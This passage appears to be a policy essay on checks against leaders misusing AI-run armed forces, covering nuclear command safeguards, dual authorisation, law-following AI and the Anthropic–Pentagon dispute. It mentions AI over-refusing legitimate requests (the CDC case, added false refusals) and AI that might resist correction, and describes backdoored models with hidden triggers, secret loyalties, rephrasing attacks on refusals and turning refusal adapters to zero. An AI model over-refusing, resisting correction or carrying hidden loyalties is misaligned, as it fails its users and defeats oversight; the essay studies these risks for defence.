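He assumes the machines are perfectly loyal, which today's AI is not. But unreliable machines wouldn't provide the check that human refusal does, because a machine that fails at random is as likely not to carry out a lawful order as an unlawful one.

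### Three types of safeguard

Nuclear states have developed three types of safeguard that Torges thinks armies could adapt. Suppose an army keeps 1,000 armed machines around the capital.

- **Integrity of command** means that the machines act only on genuine orders. Each order carries a digital signature that only the authorised commander's secret key can produce, so a hacker can't forge one.
- **Containment** limits what one failure can do. The army might divide the machines among 20 controllers running different software, so that someone who captured one controller would have 50 machines.
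- **Soundness of command** is a check on the orders themselves. The army might require a second person's approval before committing the force, or let those lower down refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Integrity and containment do almost nothing to stop a president who is staging a coup, because his signature is genuine and all 20 controllers answer to him. Containment would slow him only if human officers ran the 20 groups and some of them refused his orders. In that case the protection would come from the officers' judgement, and the division into groups would only give more people a chance to use it.

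Torges attributes the difference in support for these safeguards to incentives. Secure communications protect a commander's own control, so he will pay for them. A rule requiring him to get someone else's approval reduces his control, and he usually has to agree before anyone can adopt it.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. One aim was to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That is a sensible requirement for a weapon, but it covers only obedience and omits the duty to refuse unlawful orders, which is the part of military discipline that can check a president.

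### Locks, keys and the president

In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. American officials had worried that allied troops or a rogue officer might use the weapons without permission. A locked weapon won't arm without a code that senior commanders control, so someone who steals the weapon still can't use it.

The two-person rule covers the people who handle the weapons. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. In an underground missile control centre, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally has to act too.

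Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that in the early 1970s the unlock code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, because the officers in charge cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the case suggests that people at every level resist safeguards that limit their own freedom to act.

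The two-person rule does not apply to the president, who has sole authority to order a launch. He may consult advisers, but he doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the defense secretary can veto the order. He proves his identity with a code printed on a card, the military sends a short coded order to the crews, and land-based missiles can leave their silos within minutes. Everyone below the president is responsible for checking that the order is genuine (integrity of command), but not for judging whether it is wise.

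Officers are supposed to refuse an illegal order. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US nuclear forces, said he would tell a president if an order was illegal and would look for other options. But a launch crew sees little beyond the coded message, so it can hardly judge whether the order is legal. In 1973 Air Force Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually forced him out.

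The best-known attempt to check the president was improvised. In August 1974, as Watergate was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger is said to have told military leaders to check any unusual order from the White House with him before acting on it. In some versions they could check with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger instead, and some mention nuclear launches specifically. Nixon resigned without testing the arrangement, and the story rests largely on recollections and press accounts. No written order has come to light, and people have disputed what Schlesinger said and to whom.

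If Schlesinger did give the instruction, it had no clear legal basis, because a defense secretary can't change the president's authority. It would have relied on officers obeying the secretary over the president in a crisis. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly went over the launch procedures with senior officers and reminded them that he had to be part of the process. He later told senators that he knew he was not in the chain of command. Twice in 50 years, then, senior officials seem to have been worried enough by the lack of a formal check to improvise an informal one.

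Congress has never written a formal check into law. From 2016 onwards, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey repeatedly introduced a bill to bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, but it never passed either chamber. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested a lighter rule, under which the defense secretary would certify that an order to strike first was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. Presidents choose both officials and can dismiss them, so the rule would do more to stop an impulsive president than one who had planned ahead.

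India, by contrast, announced in 2003 that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The government also approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, in case an attack disabled the normal one. So a nuclear state can, at least on paper, give the decision to a group and still plan for the death of its leaders. But the comparison is limited because India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, which makes a slower decision less risky. India also hasn't published a voting rule for the council, and a prime minister might dominate colleagues he appointed, as Yoon did.

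All this supports Torges's view of the incentives. The United States built elaborate protection against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons by subordinates and, over the same decades, almost none against the president. An automated army could be worse in one respect, because armed robots would be well suited to occupying a country's own parliament, a task for which nuclear weapons are nearly useless.

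### Which human decides?

A rule requiring a human to make the decision keeps AI from making it, but doesn't limit what that human can decide. People often propose such rules as though they also constrained the human.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addresses the danger that a faulty warning system connected directly to the missiles could start a war nobody wanted. But a president who launched in a rage or to stay in office would still be complying with it. The statement did not change the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and it placed no new limits on Xi, who chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces.

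A rule requiring human control of weapons can still restrain a leader if it requires many people low in the chain of command, such as a separate operator for each armed drone. If one commander can approve the whole swarm, the military still complies with the rule, but the leader no longer needs many people to cooperate.

Even people low in the chain of command need time to think. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that in Operation Epic Fury the American military used Claude, through Palantir's Maven software, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer reviewing them around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each. According to Project Maven, it can now handle 5,000 a day, which would leave 17 seconds. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls approval at that pace rubber-stamping.

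### The 2027 defence bill

The American defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is the most ambitious recent attempt to put rules on military AI into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that largely follows a Democratic bill, which the Republican majority accepted. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would:

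- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leave commanders with ultimate responsibility for the use of force
- require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop them and fail-safe manual control
- require records of how the systems select targets
- write the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law
- create a database of failures and near misses
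- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

Most of these provisions keep control with commanders rather than AI. The nuclear clause is the clearest case, since it denies machines a power that no president has given them and leaves the president's own power unchanged. Some of the others might restrain a leader indirectly. Target records could later help convict him. The version of the Democratic bill published by the U.S. Senate (2026) would have operators keep a way to deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". An operator might use it to stop a machine that was correctly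 carrying out an illegal order, but this would take courage, and the president could replace the operator.

One clause in the draft deals with leader misuse more directly. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would stop the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. This would limit what a president may do with AI, whoever makes the decision. The Arms Control Association considers the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. A president could presumably turn to civilian agencies instead.

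The House took a looser approach. According to Basumallik and colleagues, its draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Knowing who gave an order makes it easier to hold that person responsible, but only afterwards. A separate House bill, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of AI-enabled weapons. For the first five years, commanders would also have to confirm AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This would catch bad targeting, but it wouldn't stop a commander who wanted to hit a particular target and could honestly confirm it.

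Existing American rules come a little closer to dual authorisation, the requirement that at least two independent people approve an order before it takes effect. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is deployed, but their approval doesn't cover the orders the weapon will later receive. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for an "urgent military need". Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, which is far too long in a coup. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft doesn't address the waiver, which leaves the waiver's future unclear.

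They found another gap in the 2026 act. It orders an assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems, but counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A powerful planning system that only a president's inner circle could use would have far fewer users.

On 14 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to advance its version of the 2027 defense bill, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which then had to pass both chambers and be signed by the president.

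That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones and a pilot scheme for securing the data in AI systems. None of these limits the person giving orders. Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the final wording on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from both drafts, so the committee's rules on human judgement, nuclear launch and domestic monitoring may not have survived the negotiations.

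### Dual authorisation for an automated force

Suppose a law limits the top commander of an army that has 2,000 armed machines. The machines can defend their own bases and shoot down incoming missiles without special permission, but the president needs a second approval to send them into a city or across a border. Each machine checks for two digital signatures and stays where it is if one is missing.

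The defense secretary would be a poor second approver because the president can replace him. In South Korea, the defense minister was part of the plot. The legislature could instead choose five people whom the president can't dismiss, such as retired judges and senior members of both main parties.

A surprise attack could leave the second approver dead or out of contact. If the law gives the decision to a single official, the machines then can't counter-attack. If any one of the five can approve, the army will almost certainly reach someone, but a president who wants to give an illegal order also has more chances to find an accomplice. The table compares four rules. It assumes that in a surprise attack each approver has a 30% chance of being dead or unreachable, that those who can be reached approve a proper order, and that in peacetime each has a 10% chance of approving an illegal one.

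| Who must approve, besides the president | Proper order blocked in a surprise attack | Illegal order approved in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 0.2% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 3% | 8% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 0.9% |

Requiring any two of five officials is better on both counts than relying on one. The percentages are invented, and they assume the five are independent. One bomb could kill them all if they worked in the same building, so they should be based in different cities. They may also belong to the same party or fear the same threats, which would make an illegal order easier to push through than the table suggests.

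There is still a 3% chance that too few approvers answer. If the president could then act alone, he could get around the approvers by cutting their phone lines or having them arrested, as Yoon tried to do with lawmakers. It would be safer to restrict what the machines may do whenever too few approvers answer. The machines could keep defending the places where they already were, and perhaps push an invader back to the border, but not enter the capital.

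The signature requirement also needs protecting. A president who controlled the engineers could have them install software that requires one signature instead of two, so a change to the software should need the same approvals as an order. Inspectors would have to check samples of the machines, since the code could contain a secret loyalty. The approvers should decide whether to commit the force at all, rather than approve each target, because nobody can seriously consider 5,000 targets a day.

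The alternative Torges mentions, refusal lower down the chain of command, would need human officers or AI that can recognise an illegal order. Dual authorisation requires less of the AI, which only has to check that an order has two signatures.

### Speed and deterrence

Military planners have a serious objection to requiring a second person to approve a nuclear launch. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the president may have ten minutes or less to decide once officers have confirmed the warning and briefed him. Finding a second approver could use up most of that time. Deterrence also works only if an enemy believes that retaliation will follow, so he might even attack because he expected the approvers to be dead, missing or arguing.

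The Pentagon's leadership applies similar reasoning to AI in general. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". If an enemy's machines react in seconds, an army whose machines must wait for two people to respond could lose those machines before either person does.

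But a five-minute delay that would use up half the time for a ten-minute decision hardly affects an invasion that takes weeks to prepare, or a plan to surround parliament on a night the leader has chosen. Misuse by leaders usually leaves time for such a delay, because the leader picks the moment. A law can therefore exempt immediate defence and still cover most of the danger. The Lieu and Markey bill restricts only the first use of nuclear weapons, and the House bill on autonomous weapons exempts missile defence.

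A president who wants a war can invoke a foreign threat to use the exemptions, just as a leader could abuse an escape clause in a conditional safeguard. Approvers would need to see the raw intelligence, and even then they might defer to him. A required vote in Congress would also weaken a threat that American allies partly rely on, namely that the United States might use nuclear weapons first if a stronger conventional army were overrunning them.

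None of this gives a president much reason to have sole control of armed machines in his own capital. An enemy army can't reach the capital in ten minutes, and deterring Russia doesn't depend on how quickly a president can deploy robots there. If legislators can win only one limit, requiring a second approval for domestic use would give up the least military advantage and protect against the clearest form of coup.

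For operations abroad, the army could measure how long dual authorisation would delay an order. It could put five approvers on call for a year, contact them without warning at random hours, including during simulated attacks on the phone network, and record how long two of them take to answer. If two nearly always answered within three minutes, the objection about delay would apply to little beyond nuclear retaliation and missile defence. If they often took an hour, the planners would have a good case for keeping dual authorisation out of fast-moving wars.

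## Can AI systems and their suppliers refuse a leader's orders?

Dual authorisation fails if a president persuades or frightens enough approvers. As a further safeguard, developers can train AI to refuse certain orders, as a soldier might, and suppliers can forbid certain uses in their contracts. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought in court over two such contract terms.

### What law-following AI would refuse

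Law-following AI is AI designed to refuse actions that break the law, even when its user or owner orders them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for it. The paper considers AI agents that could match an expert at any task a person can do at a computer. Such an agent would work loyally for its user, but only within the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever that serves its user. A henchman would still avoid many crimes, because its user might be sued or jailed. That restraint is much weaker in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state. They therefore think the case for law-following AI is strongest where AI replaces officials or exercises state power, and they want anyone deploying an agent there to show first that it follows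 the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that the check must cover cases where someone instructs the agent to break the law.

Earlier legal scholars imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. Today's models can read statutes and court rulings directly, so O'Keefe and his co-authors propose training agents to obey the law in general. They consider central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law most important, and are unsure whether agents should have to obey the rest. The agents would have legal duties but no rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares them to certain entities that Spanish law recognises without giving them legal personality.

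O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open how an agent should work out its duties when the law is unclear, and how much legal risk it may take. They think the agent might sometimes be allowed to take actions it judges could be illegal. These gaps matter because a leader staging a coup will rarely admit that an order is illegal. Yoon had a legal argument for martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to reject it.

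### One ambiguous order

Suppose AI controls the street barriers and police dispatch in a capital city. Parliament is due to vote at midnight on removing the president, and the president tells the AI to close every road around parliament because of a bomb threat. A statute lets the police clear an area in an emergency, but the constitution forbids anyone to obstruct the legislature. The attorney general says the order is lawful, and the speaker of parliament says it isn't.

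If the AI always follows the attorney general on whether an order is legal, the president can get the answer he wants by appointing someone who will give it. If the speaker of the legislature decides instead, any speaker can stop the police from acting. The AI could instead predict how a court would rule. This would make it more independent of both officials, but it would give influence to the company that trained the AI. The AI also may not know whether a reported bomb is real.

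An AI could decide whether to refuse an order by comparing the two mistakes it might make. Let *p* be the probability that the order is illegal, *H* the harm of obeying an illegal order and *C* the harm of refusing a lawful one. The AI should refuse if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If blocking the vote illegally would be 20 times worse than leaving the roads open during a real bomb threat, the AI should refuse once *p* exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. With a threshold that low, it would refuse many orders in real emergencies.

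An AI ordered to close the roads to parliament would do better to carry out only part of the order. It could close the roads to ordinary traffic, let legislators through after a search, and send the dispute to a judge on call. If nobody can reach the judge, the partial closure stays in place and parliament can still vote.

This only works if a law has already named the judge and the fallback. Some orders, such as an order to shoot down an aircraft, can't be split. Refusing to act can also help a plotter if a few machines obey him while the rest do nothing.

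### Legality and legitimacy

A model specification is a document that states how a developer's AI should behave, and the developer trains the AI to follow it. Forethought wants developers to put rules against coups in these documents, including a rule that the AI must follow the law.

Obeying the law may not be enough. In one of Forethought's illustrations, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will then help with unethical but legal tasks, which could include building a secret loyalty into the next model. A president whose party controls the legislature can similarly get round law-following AI by changing the law first.

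Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases, Anthropic wants Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. If AI lets a plotter do without the soldiers and officials who might have refused to help, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in their place. The constitution says Claude should do so even if the request comes from Anthropic.

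The disadvantage is that legitimacy is even more open to dispute than legality. A government could reasonably ask why a company's idea of a fair process should decide what its software does.

The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rule out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. But OpenAI words these limits largely as promises about what it will allow, so its leaders would decide how to interpret them. OpenAI also tells its models not to enforce the law on their own initiative, for instance by whistleblowing. An OpenAI model could therefore refuse to help with a coup, but it wouldn't give anyone else the warning that Davidson would like AI to give.

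Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, an education technology magazine, the draft ranks human control above capability and autonomy, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Putting human control first protects people against AI that acts outside human control, but protection against misuse by leaders depends on which humans have control and what they may order.

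Documents written for public models may not apply to the versions that governments use. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, differs from the commercial one. The commercial version has three layers of protection: its training, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the detection software can only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, so protection against misuse depends almost entirely on the model's training and the contract.

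### Will trained refusals hold?

A written rule against helping with coups doesn't show that a model will follow it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on misuse in general. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude write about 18,000 stories and advice transcripts illustrating the principles in its constitution, then used them to train small add-ons for other companies' models. To isolate the effect of the principles, they made a second set of add-ons from a handbook about careful work with no ethical content, and subtracted the second set from the first.

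They then tried to trick the models into helping with harmful requests. In the main model they tested, the subtracted add-ons raised the share of failed attacks by about 30 percentage points when the attacks spanned several turns of conversation. This is encouraging because the training material contained no harmful requests or tricks, so the principles seem to have carried over to attacks the models had never seen.

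But the models were small, and the attacks used ordinary harmful requests rather than orders from a head of state. The add-ons also made the models refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests, an increase an army wouldn't accept for routine work.

Two of the other results are worrying for government use. First, training on the careful-work handbook alone made the models easier to trick, so an agency that trains a model further on its own manuals might unintentionally weaken its refusals. Second, whoever runs the model can raise or lower the strength of the add-on by changing one number. Lowet and Kurzeja present this as a convenience for companies that want to tighten protection during a suspicious session, but a leader who controlled the computers could set the strength to zero.

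A direct test of refusal could use 200 pairs of orders that differ in one fact. For instance, the police might have a warrant to arrest a legislator in one order but not in the other. The orders would come from presidents, generals and the developer's own chief executive, and some plots would be split into steps that look harmless on their own. Testers would give the orders to the government version of the model and count both the illegal orders it obeyed and the lawful ones it refused.

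Even a very good score on refusal tests might not be enough. If a model wrongly obeys an illegal order 1% of the time, and a leader can rephrase the order 200 times, the chance that it obeys at least once is about 87%. Human officers who are asked repeatedly get tired of it and start telling other people. Copies of a model are nearly identical, so wording that works on one will probably work on thousands. A plotter has to win over each colonel separately. Reporting every refusal to someone outside the leader's control would help with both problems, because the leader could no longer experiment in private.

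### Controls on the people who train the model

Model specifications do little against an executive who can secretly change how a model is trained. To make the next model obey him, the head of an AI company would need training data or code that teaches that loyalty, a way to get it into the training run, and some assurance that nobody will notice.

Separation of duties requires one person to propose a change to an AI system's training and another to approve it. An executive who wants to make an improper change then needs an accomplice, unless he can dismiss an approver who refuses. Logs record who changed what and how much computing power each training run used. They need to be stored where the executive can't edit them, or he could delete the relevant entries.

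Access controls limit who can copy a model or use a version without its safety training. Companies usually design security to stop outsiders and junior staff, and senior executives can get exceptions. Forethought wants security that also stops senior executives. For this to work, the engineers who manage access would have to be able to refuse the chief executive without losing their jobs.

These controls weaken once AI does the engineers' work. Forethought proposes training the AI systems that do research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. It also wants developers to share information with outsiders about what their models can do and how they use their computing power.

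Audits are meant to find loyalties that a model already has. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the training code, because testing the model's behaviour is unlikely to be enough. Suppose a model becomes disloyal only when it reads a particular four-word phrase, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000⁴, or 10 quadrillion, possible phrases, so testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 years. Auditors with the training data might find examples containing the phrase much sooner.

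Developers can already train hidden behaviour into an AI model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers knew what to look for because they had put the behaviour there themselves, but an auditor would not know.

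### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

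That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

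On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused on the 26th and offered, as he had before, to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

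On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "I think we are very close here".

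OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the promised safety layer "safety theater". Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

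Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. According to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban stood regardless. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries.

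Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are hard to explain. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second law, disagreed and upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust were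 enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Lin's ruling has blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from military contracts under the second law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has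 reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

Most of this is discouraging for anyone hoping that suppliers will restrain leaders. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will have noticed. Even Lin's ruling gives suppliers only limited protection. She agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that she left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. If the appeals court's ruling stands, a government can treat a refusal to remove such limits as a security risk.

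The limits were also weak. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. An official who ignored them would probably have been caught only if somebody leaked what had happened.

### Should a company have a veto?

In February 2026, Michael raised the democratic objection that a company nobody elected should not overrule a government that voters can remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the future of the armed forces. The objection applies whoever is president, because a company that could stop an illegal war could also stop a lawful one or trade its consent for favours.

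The argument is most persuasive against case-by-case approval. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. If so, an executive could have ended up deciding whether an operation went ahead. Amodei says Anthropic never objected to a particular operation, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies.

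A limit that both sides agree on in advance gives a company much less power, because the government knows what it is buying and can choose another supplier. This holds only while comparable suppliers exist. If one company had far better AI than its rivals, its terms of service would in effect become national policy.

Companies' consciences offer little protection against a leader, because the leader needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could each do the job and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be about 33%. Commercial pressure would probably lower that chance.

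A statute would answer both problems by binding every supplier and leaving the choice of limits to elected legislators. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, complains that Congress has left Americans' privacy to contract talks between a few officials and an AI company. The Cato Institute also thinks surveillance and autonomous weapons are questions for Congress. A statute could require AI that the government uses to refuse orders to:

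- stop legislators or judges from meeting
- detain legislators, judges or candidates without a warrant
- alter or stop the counting of votes
- give any AI system a hidden loyalty, or delete the records of its orders.

The list is short because each extra item gives the AI more chances to refuse something lawful. It also includes secret loyalties, which an AI that only followed existing law might help create. Legislators would still need to specify which judge settles a dispute, such as one over whether a warrant is valid.

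Another objection is that AI which refuses orders is harder to control. A commander may need it when nobody can stop to argue with it, and an enemy might trick it into refusing with a forged court ruling. Unwanted refusals do happen. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this, but there may not be time for such a fix during a battle.

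Narrow rules reduce this risk a lot. None of the four limits would affect air defence or a campaign abroad. The Pentagon can also test a delivered model for unwanted refusals before relying on it, as it already does with new versions of Claude, because the model doesn't change on its own. Forged rulings are harder to deal with, though courts could sign their orders digitally, as commanders would.

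People who worry about AI escaping human control raise a deeper version of the objection. If developers teach AI that its own judgement can override a president's, it might later use that judgement to resist being corrected. Anthropic tries to avoid this in its constitution, which says Claude may decline to take part in something but should not lie, sabotage the work or resist shutdown. A president could then shut down an AI that had refused to close parliament, but he would still need to find someone else to do it.

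If an AI refuses an order, the leader may have to ask a person to carry it out, such as a police officer, who might also refuse. Refusal by AI can therefore restore some of the practical check on leaders, provided the government still employs enough people to do the work and the leader can't quickly replace the AI with a more obedient one. A government that had already dismissed most of its police would have too few officers to carry out even a lawful order that the AI had refused by mistake, so it would be under strong pressure to remove the refusals.

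## Do legal limits hold against the leader they bind?

A law could forbid a government from removing the refusals from its AI, but a leader who wants them removed also runs the departments that carry out the law. Most legal safeguards against misuse by leaders have this problem. Congress has passed several laws to limit presidents since the 1970s, and the record of those laws gives some idea of which limits on AI would hold.

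### What people propose and what exists

Six legal safeguards come up most often: a ban on partisan use of government AI, buying AI from several suppliers, access for legislators of every party, independent auditors, protection for whistleblowers, and limits on any single national AI project. As of December 2026, hardly any of them exist in American law in a form that would bind a president.

Forethought recommends a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. The closest American law is the Hatch Act of 1939, which bars federal employees from using their official position to influence elections but exempts the president and vice-president. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are politically neutral. He can revoke it at any time, and his appointees decide what counts as neutral.

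Buying from several suppliers is common practice but not a general legal duty. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. Using several suppliers is meant to prevent one with a secret loyalty from subverting the whole force. But Davidson thinks a tenth of a force might be enough for a coup, and eight suppliers with equal shares would each provide 12.5% of the force. An army would need at least eleven suppliers to keep every share below a tenth. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all build on one company's AI, because that company could then subvert all of them. These measures would not stop a president who openly commands every supplier's machines.

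Forethought proposes different access rules for each AI capability. Several government bodies would oversee military AI, the people who defend critical computer systems would get hacking tools first, and AI that plans political strategy would go to the public, or at least to every party, so that the opposition could foresee a manoeuvre. American law has a precedent in its rules on covert action, which require the president to inform the intelligence committees or, in extraordinary cases, eight congressional leaders, four from each party.

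The government's early access to AI has no such rule. Newsday (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which federal officials can vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. The president's officials may therefore see new AI weeks before the opposition does. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged Trump to publish the review framework, which he had kept confidential.

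Independent audits are the safeguard closest to happening, through a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company xAI signed with the White House in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, describes a four-point plan that includes internal controls, outside evaluation and review by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

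On 3 December the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold its first board review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

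The auditors may also look for the wrong thing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor with that brief would look for AI that breaks into systems on its own, and could easily miss a secret loyalty that a chief executive had ordered.

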